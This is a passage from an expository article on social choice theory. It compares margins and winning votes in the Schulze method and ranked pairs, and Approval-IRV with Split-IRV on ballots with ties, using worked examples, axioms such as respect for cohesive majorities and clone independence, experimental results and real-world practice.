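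The Schulze method with winning votes respects cohesive majorities, by the proof above, and is also independent of clones on ballots with ties. If every voter ranks an outsider above all the clones, below all of them or level with all of them, the outsider has the same number of votes for and against it in each contest with a clone. These links are equally strong under any of the four measures, so the proof for strict rankings works without change. Delemazure and Peters note that their definition of clones for ballots with ties is equivalent to Schulze's. Independence of clones is a stricter requirement under this definition than under Tideman's, which did not count candidates as clones if a voter ranked one of them level with an outsider.

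The Schulze method is also outside their family, because it is monotonic and every rule in the family violates monotonicity. The only doubt is whether the method is "natural", a term with no exact definition. Organisations had used it for more than twenty years when the question appeared in print, so it would be difficult to call it artificial.

Ranked pairs with winning votes is a weaker answer because its independence of clones depends on how you break ties.

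With winning votes, the Schulze method keeps all the properties that set it apart from minimax, but its other failures remain, such as its violation of positive involvement.

### When opposite ballots do not cancel out

The best argument for margins concerns voters who disagree completely. Suppose six more people vote in the nine-voter election. Three vote a > {b, c} and the other three vote the exact reverse, {b, c} > a. Reversal cancellation extends the neutral reversal principle from the last section to tied ballots: adding any ballot together with its reverse should not change the result. Margins always satisfy this, but winning votes does not:

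| Victory | Votes before | Votes after |
|---|---|---|
| c over b | 6–3 | 6–3 |
| a over c | 5–4 | 8–7 |
| b over a | 4–2 | 7–5 |

With winning votes, adding the six new voters changes the winner from a to b. These voters are indifferent between b and c, and half rank a above both while the other half rank a below both. They therefore add equal support to each side of the two contests that involve a. The victory of b over a now has more winning votes than the victory of c over b, which becomes the weakest victory. Under margins, c wins both before and after the new voters are added.

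The new result still satisfies respect for cohesive majorities. Eight of the fifteen voters rank a top, but three of them also rank b top, so the axiom allows b to win. But it is hard to see what in the six voters' ballots would justify preferring b to a.

This can happen only when the opposite ballots contain ties. A strict ranking and its reverse add one voter to each side of every contest, so all the winning votes rise by the same amount and their order stays the same. A ballot with ties and its reverse add voters only to the contests between candidates they don't tie, which makes those contests stronger relative to the rest.

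Respect for cohesive majorities depends on the same feature. As the last section showed, the margin between a and b is the same whether two voters accept both equally or disagree about them. The winning-votes count differs, because two voters who disagree add one vote to each side, while two indifferent voters add none.

### What a tied ranking means

The fairest measure depends on why voters tied the candidates. Winning votes suits ties for first place, because those voters are probably happy with either candidate. In the nine-voter election, the three voters who rank {a, b} > c did not rank b above a, so it seems wrong to count half of each of them towards b's victory over a.

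Ties at the bottom are more ambiguous. A voter may leave two candidates unranked out of dislike for both, or because the voter knows nothing about either. Green-Armytage gives an example in which the two measures disagree:

| Voters | Ballot |
|---|---|
| 45 | a |
| 12 | b |
| 14 | b > c > a |
| 29 | c > b > a |

Here b beats a by 55 to 45, a beats c by 45 to 43, and c beats b by 29 to 26. Under margins, a's victory over c is the weakest because it is the closest, so c wins. Under winning votes, c's victory over b is the weakest because only 29 voters support it, so b wins. The 45 voters who rank only a express no preference between b and c. Discounting c's victory over b is right if you think their abstention leaves that result unsettled, but there is little reason to discount it if you think they left the decision to the others.

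An example by Juho Laatu, on the web page *"Winning votes" versus "margins"*, is harder for winning votes to handle. In it, 1,000 voters vote a > b and 1,000 vote c > d, each leaving the other two candidates unranked. One more person votes d > b. Then d beats a and b by 1,001 to 1,000 each, and b beats c by the same score. Candidate d loses only to c, by 1,000 to 1.

Winning votes treats a 1,000-to-1 victory as weaker than a 1,001-to-1,000 victory. The path from d to c through b has strength 1,001, while the path back has strength 1,000, so d wins under the Schulze method. A single ballot elects d, even though every voter in d's own party ranked d second. Under margins, c's victory over d has strength 999, and d cannot win until about 500 people vote d > b. In this example, margins give the more sensible result.

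The example is artificial because it needs two equal parties whose supporters completely ignore each other. But less exact versions could occur in a club where members rank only the people they know.

### Which ballots each measure rewards

The measures also affect how voters can gain by leaving their ballots incomplete. In the 100-voter election from the first section, the 45 supporters of a can keep the Condorcet winner, b, from winning under margins by ranking only a. This fails under winning votes, because a then beats c with 65 votes, b beats a with 55, and c beats b with 35. The victory of c over b is the weakest, so b still wins.

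This protection is general. Suppose all voters have strict preferences, b is the Condorcet winner, and only voters who prefer a to b leave candidates off their ballots. Doing so removes preferences but never adds any, so fewer than half of the voters rank any given rival above b. More than half still rank b above a. Therefore a cannot win under either method with winning votes.

Under margins, leaving b off the ballot has half the effect of burying b below c, because each such ballot moves the margin between b and c by 1 instead of 2. Burying b with a complete ranking works equally well under margins and winning votes, because the two measures order defeats the same way when every ballot is a strict ranking.

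Winning votes has the opposite problem, because voters can gain by inventing preferences. Suppose the 45 voters have no preference between b and c and rank only a. Under winning votes b wins. If each of them instead tosses a coin to decide between b > c and c > b, about half will vote c > b. If at least 21 do, c's victory over b has at least 56 votes, more than b's 55 over a, and a wins. This happens about seven times in ten. Under margins a wins without the coins, which on average leave the margin between b and c unchanged. *"Winning votes" versus "margins"* makes the general point that voters under winning votes can imitate margins by tossing a coin whenever they would otherwise rank two candidates equally.

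An honest tie at the top of the ballot is more useful under winning votes than under margins. The same page gives an example with 20 voters, of whom 9 vote b > c > a, 6 vote c > a > b, and 5 vote a > b > c. Under both measures b wins, because its 11 to 9 defeat by a is the weakest. The six voters who rank b last would prefer a. To elect a under margins, they have to rank a above their favourite, c. Under winning votes they only need to vote {a, c} > b, because c's victory over a then has only 9 votes and becomes the weakest, so a wins.

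This follows from respect for cohesive majorities. Once the six voters tie a with c, 11 of the 20 voters rank a top and none of them ranks b top, so b must lose.

The page also estimates how often this matters in random three-candidate elections where ballots may contain ties. About one election in 19 has a cycle. In 74 per cent of those under margins, and 67 per cent under winning votes, some voters can gain only by ranking another candidate above their real favourite. The difference is fairly small, and random ballots are a poor model of real voters.

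The Burlington and Alaska elections support using margins, since burying the Condorcet winner would have worked there only under winning votes. Winning votes protects better against voters who stop ranking candidates early, but margins can protect better against voters who rank a hopeless candidate above a strong rival.

### Which measure organisations use

Debian counts winning votes. Its constitution measures the strength of a defeat by how many voters prefer the winner to the loser. If two defeats tie on this count, the one with more voters on the losing side is weaker. Apart from its special rules on quorums and supermajorities, Debian has therefore used a method that respects cohesive majorities since 2003, long before the axiom got its current name.

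The voting service CIVS lets the person running a poll choose the rule. One option on its page *The Marquis de Condorcet* is Eppley's Maximize Affirmed Majorities, a version of ranked pairs that orders victories by winning votes. According to the page, the choice usually makes no difference if you only need a winner. It never affects the winner when there is a Condorcet winner.

Schulze's method works with any of the four measures, but he calls the margin and the ratio the most intuitive. His paper ends with model rules that an organisation or legislature could adopt. These rules define the strength of a path by its smallest margin, so they would elect c in the nine-voter election.

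An organisation that copies Schulze's text can avoid this by redefining the strength of a link from x to y as N[x,y] if x beats y and zero otherwise. The change is worth making if the ballot invites voters to rank several favourites equal first. The case for it is weaker if nearly all the ties come from members who rank only the few candidates they know, because elections like Laatu's are then more likely than a divided majority at the top.

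## How does instant runoff work on ballots with ties, and how does it compare?

Ordinary IRV counts each ballot for its highest-ranked surviving candidate, so it needs a rule for ballots on which several survivors tie for the highest place. Split-IRV divides one vote equally among them, and Approval-IRV gives each of them a full vote. Without ties, both are ordinary IRV. With ties and at least four candidates, Approval-IRV respects cohesive majorities and resists clones, while Split-IRV does neither. Neither rule always elects the Condorcet winner when one exists.

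### Sharing one vote

The idea of splitting votes comes from the single transferable vote (STV), the version of instant runoff for elections that fill several seats. Candidates who reach a quota win seats and pass on their surplus votes, and if nobody reaches the quota, the candidate with the fewest votes is eliminated. Meek's *A New Approach to the Single Transferable Vote* (1994, a reprint of a paper dated 1968) treats a ballot with A and B tied above C as two half-votes, one for the order A, B, C and one for B, A, C. Three tied candidates give six orders, each worth a sixth of a vote.

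Ten tied candidates can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, but there is no need to list them all. The results are the same if each of the t remaining candidates tied at the top of a ballot gets 1/t of a point, with the shares recalculated after every elimination. With one seat to fill, this method is Split-IRV.

Meek argued for allowing ties because strict rankings force voters to invent preferences. For example, a voter who wants to put one disliked candidate last must first rank everyone else, including people the voter knows nothing about. Warren (1996), in *STV and Equality of Preference*, agreed that avoiding this is the main benefit of ties, but gave an example in which a tie at the top backfires. In an election for three seats, a voter who likes A and B can get either of them elected by ranking that one first. If the voter ties them, each gets half a vote, both stay in the count, and another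 candidate, E, is eliminated instead. E's votes then elect F, and neither A nor B wins. Hill (1996), in *Equality of preference*, found this unconvincing because the supporters of A and B have exactly as many votes as those of E and F (7.5), so the example is about how to resolve a dead heat.

Hill (2001), in *Difficulties with equality of preference*, raised more practical problems. Voters who put B and C level in second place may number the next candidate 3 or 4, and the instructions have to say which is allowed. Also, with five candidates, one voter may rank A, B and C and stop, while another adds D and E as equal last. Meek would count the first ballot as a partial abstention and share out the second, although both express the same order. Hill's program treats both as abstentions after C. In one real election, it also had to handle ballots that ranked all the candidates equal first.

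The second problem disappears when there is only one seat. A ballot that ties all the remaining candidates adds the same amount to each, so it cannot affect who is eliminated next.

Hill concluded that the complications might outweigh the benefits, but added that organisations that allowed ties reported no difficulties and that many of their voters valued the option. According to Mollison's *Fair votes in practice* (2023), the first organisations to allow ties were the John Muir Trust, a conservation charity, in 1998 and the London Mathematical Society in 1999. The London Mathematical Society's *Single Transferable Vote* (2012) tells members that they may rank candidates equally and that the count divides transferred votes equally among tied candidates. The John Muir Trust (2024) still allowed ties when it filled five vacancies on its board. Both use the multi-seat version, so their experience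 shows that voters can cope with tied ballots but is little evidence of how well Split-IRV chooses a single winner.

### Counting the vote in full

Approval-IRV gives a full point to every survivor at the top of a ballot, eliminates the candidate with the fewest points, and repeats. It combines IRV with approval voting, in which voters mark every candidate they find acceptable and the one with the most marks wins. The Swedish mathematician Lars Edvard Phragmén proposed something similar around 1903 for ballots with two levels of approval. Svante Janson came across the idea in 2016 while studying the history of Swedish voting methods, and suggested that it might have advantages over splitting. Delemazure and Peters took up that suggestion. They illustrate Approval-IRV with five voters:

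| Voter | Ballot |
|---|---|
| 1 | {a, b} > c > d |
| 2 | {a, b, d} > c |
| 3 | b > {a, c} > d |
| 4 | c > a > {b, d} |
| 5 | d > a > c > b |

The two counts diverge in the first round:

| Round | Approval-IRV | Out | Split-IRV | Out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a 2, b 3, c 1, d 2 | c | a 5/6, b 11/6, c 1, d 4/3 | a |
| 2 | a 3, b 3, d 2 | d | b 5/2, c 1, d 3/2 | c |
| 3 | a 4, b 3 | b | b 3, d 2 | d |

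Approval-IRV elects a, and Split-IRV elects b. Candidate a is the Condorcet winner, beating b by 2 to 1 and both c and d by 3 to 1, so the Schulze method and ranked pairs also elect a. Split-IRV eliminates a first because a shares the top place on both ballots that rank it there.

The same thing happens in the 100-voter election in which b beats a by 49 to 4. Under Split-IRV, b starts with 23.5 points, half a point for each of its 47 shared first places, and is eliminated first, so a wins. Approval-IRV counts all 47 in full and elects b, the Condorcet winner.

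### Why Approval-IRV respects cohesive majorities

Suppose more than half of the voters rank candidate a first, alone or tied. If a wins under Approval-IRV, the axiom holds. If not, consider the round in which a is eliminated.

Until then, a is still in the race, so none of these voters' ballots has moved below its top level, and a has points from more than half of the voters. Since a has the fewest points, every other survivor also has points from more than half. Any two majorities share at least one voter, so each survivor has points from some member of the majority that ranked a top. That voter's ballot is still at its top level, so the voter ranked the survivor level with a. The eventual winner is one of these survivors, so at least one member of the majority ranked the winner top.

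The proof does not work for Split-IRV, because a majority that shares its votes may give a much less than half of the points. Delemazure and Peters show the failure with 37 voters:

| Voters | Ballot |
|---|---|
| 10 | d > {a, b, c} |
| 8 | {b, c, d} > a |
| 5 | {a, c} > d > b |
| 5 | {a, b} > d > c |
| 9 | {a, b, c} > d |

The 19 voters in the last three groups are a majority, and all of them rank candidate a top and none ranks d top. Split-IRV eliminates a first, because a has 8 points, b and c have about 8.17 each, and d has about 12.67. In the second round, b and c have about 12.17 points each and d still has 12.67, so b or c is eliminated next. In either case, d beats the other by 19 to 18.

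In the first round of Approval-IRV, a has 19 points, b and c have 22 each, and d has 18, so d is eliminated. Candidate a then has 29 points and b and c have 32 each, so a is eliminated next, leaving b and c tied. Delemazure and Peters name a as the winner, but their ballots produce a tie between b and c. The axiom permits a, b or c to win.

With three candidates, Split-IRV respects cohesive majorities. Suppose x members of the majority rank a alone on top and the other t tie a with b on top. If b or c goes out first, c cannot win, because the whole majority backs a in the final round. If a goes out first, b had at least as many points as a, so voters outside the majority gave b at least x points. The t members who tied a with b now back b too, so b has at least x + t points in the final round, which is more than half.

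Approval-IRV gives a similar guarantee to majorities that agree on a group. If more than half of the voters rank every member of a group at least as high as every outsider, the winner is either a member or someone whom one of those voters ranks level with a member. The Schulze method and ranked pairs guarantee the same if they measure a victory's strength by its winning votes. Suppose no voter in the majority ranks an outsider x level with a member. Then every member beats x with more than half of the votes. Any chain of victories from x to a member must include an outsider's victory over a member, which nobody in the majority supports. The chain is therefore weaker than the members' victories over x, so x cannot win.

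### What happens when a clone enters

Split-IRV is also vulnerable to clones. Here c and c′ are clones, and there are 15 voters:

| Voters | Ballot |
|---|---|
| 2 | {c, c′} > a > b |
| 4 | b > a > {c, c′} |
| 9 | {a, c, c′} > b |

Under Split-IRV, a has 3 points and the others have 4 each, so a is eliminated first. Then b is eliminated, and the two clones tie for the win. If c′ had not stood, the nine voters would have split their votes two ways instead of three. The scores would have been 4.5 for a, 4 for b and 6.5 for c, so b would have been eliminated and a would have beaten c by 8.5 to 6.5. Adding c′ therefore takes votes from a and moves the win from a to the clones.

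Approval-IRV elects a either way, because a non-clone's score does not depend on how many clones tie for first on a ballot. No clone can score more than a single candidate would have in its place, so clones may be eliminated earlier than that candidate would have been, until only one is left. The count then continues as if only that clone had stood.

### The two theorems

Delemazure and Peters's theorems cover rules that eliminate the candidate with the lowest score in each round. The number of points a ballot gives a candidate may depend on the candidate's level and on how many candidates are on each level. A higher level never gets fewer points than a lower one, and the bottom level gets zero points. This large family includes Approval-IRV, Split-IRV, versions of Baldwin's rule, and some odd rules that nobody would propose.

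The first theorem, mentioned in the previous section, is that with four or more candidates, only Approval-IRV both respects cohesive majorities and resists clones. Other rules meet just one of these conditions. A rule that uses approval scores until three candidates remain and then splits ties for the top respects cohesive majorities but does not resist clones. Another variant gives half a point to each top candidate whenever a ballot has a tie at the top or only two levels. It resists clones, but a cohesive majority can lose under it.

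The Schulze method with winning votes also has both properties but is outside the family, so the theorem does not show that Approval-IRV is better than it.

IRV's monotonicity failures arise when a winner takes first places from another candidate, so Delemazure and Peters consider only changes that take no first places from anyone. Their axiom, indifference monotonicity, requires that a winning candidate still win if some voters who ranked that candidate alone on a level move the candidate up to join the level directly above. They prove in their second theorem that Approval-IRV is the only rule in the family that satisfies this axiom and agrees with IRV on strict rankings.

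An election with 35 voters, adapted from the 17-voter example of IRV's monotonicity failure, shows the difference:

| Voters | Ballot |
|---|---|
| 12 | a > b > c |
| 11 | c > a > b |
| 8 | b > c > a |
| 4 | b > a > c |

IRV eliminates c, and a then beats b by 23 to 12. If the last four voters switch to a > b > c, IRV eliminates b instead, and c beats a by 19 to 16. Suppose instead that these four voters rank a and b as tied, voting {a, b} > c. Under Approval-IRV, a gains four points from the original count and b loses none, so a, b and c score 16, 12 and 11. IRV still eliminates c, and a wins. Under Split-IRV, a gains two points and b loses two, so the scores are 14, 10 and 11, b is eliminated, and c wins. The Schulze method and ranked pairs elect a in all three versions of the ballots, whether they use margins or winning votes.

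The proof is that when the winner joins a higher level, the winner's scores can only rise and the other candidates' scores stay the same. The candidates can therefore be eliminated in the same order as before.

### Supporting a compromise without abandoning a favourite

This property gives voters a safer way to prevent results like those in Burlington and Alaska. In Burlington, 371 of Wright's supporters would have had to rank Montroll first to elect him under IRV. Under Approval-IRV, 428 could have elected him by ranking the two men equally. Montroll would then have had 2,982 points to Kiss's 2,981, so Kiss would have been eliminated and Montroll would have beaten Wright. Split-IRV would have required 741 such ballots.

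In Alaska, Begich would have won under either rule if 5,164 of the voters who ranked Palin first and Begich second had ranked the two equally. Under IRV, half as many of these voters could have elected him, but they would have had to rank him above Palin.

Delemazure and Peters note that a voter sometimes still has to rank the compromise candidate alone at the top, because a tie for first is not enough. The Schulze method and ranked pairs would have elected Montroll and Begich without any voter changing their ballot, since each was the Condorcet winner in his election.

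Ranking another candidate equal to a favourite can also make the favourite lose. If a leads b by 51 to 49 and three of a's supporters rank the two equally, b wins under Approval-IRV by 52 to 51. Approval-IRV still keeps IRV's later-no-harm property for candidates ranked strictly lower.

### What the experiments found

Delemazure and Peters also compared the two rules on simulated and real preferences, drawing 10,000 elections of 500 voters from each source. In the simulated elections, voters ranked ten candidates at random, by their distance on a line or a plane, or by following one of four reference rankings with some variation. The real rankings came from online surveys around the French presidential elections of 2017 and 2022 and from two Irish elections of 2002, with 9 to 14 candidates.

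All of these were strict rankings. For the real sources, the researchers dropped every voter who had not ranked all the candidates, which left only 404 from the 2017 French survey. They then used a weighted coin toss to decide whether to tie each pair of adjacent candidates on a ballot. For voters and candidates placed on a map, they also tried tying candidates at similar distances from the voter.

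The researchers then judged each winner by the original rankings. With ties allowed, both rules elected candidates with a higher average Borda score than IRV did on the strict rankings in almost every source, except when voters ranked at random. The researchers attribute this to IRV depending mostly on first places, while ties let a rule take into account candidates whom many voters rank near the top.

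Approval-IRV did better than Split-IRV on each measure of quality:

- Its winners had higher Borda scores in every main comparison, although Split-IRV did better in some additional tests with nearly random preferences.
- When voters and candidates had positions on a map, its winners were closer to the voters on average. The measure, called distortion, divides the voters' total distance to the winner by their total distance to the best-placed candidate.
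- It elected the Condorcet winner more often when there was one.

Split-IRV agreed more often with ordinary IRV. That is a reason to prefer it only if you think IRV's original choice was right.

The gains were modest. In the chart for one of the Irish elections, the average Borda scores are around 6.1 to 6.2 points per voter, out of 8. In the two-dimensional model, they range from about 6.8 to 7.3 out of 9. The Borda comparison probably favours Approval-IRV, because the Borda score rewards broad support, which Approval-IRV encourages by counting every tied top choice in full. A coin toss may also tie two candidates whom the voter sees as very different, whereas real voters presumably tie candidates they find similar.

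Delemazure and Peters did not include the Schulze method or ranked pairs in these experiments. Both would elect the Condorcet winner of the tied ballots whenever there was one, but that need not be the Condorcet winner of the original rankings, so a test could be informative. Working through small elections by hand at least shows how the rules can differ. In each of the following, the Schulze method and ranked pairs give the same result:

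| Election | Margins | Winning votes | Approval-IRV | Split-IRV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 voters, above | a | a | a | b |
| 15 voters with a clone, above | a | a | a | c or c′ |
| 37 voters, above | b, c or d | a | b or c | d |
| 100 voters, b beats a by 49 to 4 | b | b | b | a |
| 9 voters, c wins by margins | c | a | a | a |
| 100 strict rankings, first section | b | b | a | a |

The first four follow examples that Delemazure and Peters chose to make particular points, three of them against Split-IRV, so the table cannot show how often the rules disagree. The last two show the main trade-off, which is that Approval-IRV avoids the failure that margins cause in the nine-voter election but still eliminates a Condorcet winner who has few first places. Winning votes avoids both problems.

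A rule that elects the Condorcet winner when there is one, and uses Approval-IRV otherwise, would also avoid both, but it is not independent of clones. In the 100 strict rankings, it elects b. If three clones replace b and form a majority cycle among themselves, there is no longer a Condorcet winner, so the rule uses Approval-IRV, which elects a.

### Tied ballots in real elections

Delemazure and Peters found ties on 0.4 per cent of the San Francisco ballots, although the instructions did not allow them. Some of these ballots had two first choices, some ranked one candidate below all the others, and some amounted to approval votes. Voters might tie candidates much more often if the ballot invited them to.

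American officials call a ballot with tied candidates an overvote. In many places they count it for any candidates ranked alone above the tie, but set it aside when the count reaches the tied rank, even if the voter ranked other candidates below. A ballot with two first choices therefore counts for nobody. Delemazure and Peters cite a 2021 council election in Portland, Maine, in which treating overvotes differently would have changed the winner. In San Francisco, precincts with lower median incomes tended to have a larger share of tied ballots (the correlation was −0.4), so discarding them probably affects poorer neighbourhoods more.

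Allowing ties would help most where voters must rank many candidates. Australian voters must rank every candidate for the House of Representatives, and in 2022 about a fifth of voters had ten or more to rank. In American cities that allow only three to five ranks, ties would let voters support more candidates than there are ranks. However, the instructions for a ballot with ties are harder to explain, and new mistakes could offset some of the gain.

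Many people will object that Approval-IRV gives some voters more votes than others, because a ballot that ties three candidates at the top adds three points to the count, while a ballot with one favourite adds only one. The best reply is that eliminations depend on who has more points than whom, and a ballot can change the difference between any two surviving candidates by at most one point, however many it ties. Someone who ties a, b and c at the top helps each of them against d as much as a voter with one favourite would, but gives up any say between the three. Split-IRV answers the objection more directly, since every ballot is worth one point in total, but a voter who ties three candidates then has only a third of a point to use for each of them against d. Whether voters would accept this defence of Approval-IRV is an open question, which Delemazure and Peters suggest studying.

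Approval-IRV is also easy to count by hand. Officials put each ballot in the pile of one of its top candidates and add a coloured token to the pile of each of its other top candidates. When a candidate is eliminated, they discard the tokens in that pile and re-sort its ballots. If a ballot has another surviving top candidate, it replaces one of the tokens in that candidate's pile. Otherwise, officials repeat the process with the candidates at the ballot's next level. This doesn't work for Split-IRV, because an elimination changes the shares on ballots in other piles. The Schulze method and ranked pairs need a tally for every pair of candidates, but polling places can count these separately and officials can add them up.

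If candidates tie for last place, Delemazure and Peters follow every possible order of elimination and elect every candidate who wins in at least one of them. Finding all these winners is NP-complete in general but practical for an ordinary election, because with ten candidates there are only 1,024 possible sets of survivors.

Recent American proposals tend to offer IRV and approval voting as alternatives. The substitute version of the Utah Legislature's bill *Municipal Elections Amendments* (2025) would extend the state's pilot of alternative voting methods to 2036 and let participating towns choose either one. Delemazure and Peters suggest Approval-IRV as a compromise between supporters of the two methods. Any such change would have to build on ranked-choice elections, which 18 American cities and counties held in 2025, according to FairVote's *Ranked choice voting in 2025*.

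### The rules side by side on tied ballots

The Schulze method and ranked pairs are also monotonic on ballots with ties. The earlier proofs require only that raising a candidate never weakens that candidate's victories or strengthens their defeats, which is true of both margins and winning votes.

| Property | Schulze and ranked pairs, margins | Schulze and ranked pairs, winning votes | Approval-IRV | Split-IRV |
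|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respects unanimous majorities | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Respects cohesive majorities | no | yes | yes | only with three candidates |
| Elects the Condorcet winner | yes | yes | no | no |
| Independence of clones | yes, for ranked pairs with the right tie-break | yes, for ranked pairs with the right tie-break | yes | no |
| Monotonicity | yes | yes | no | no |
| Indifference monotonicity | yes | yes | yes | no |
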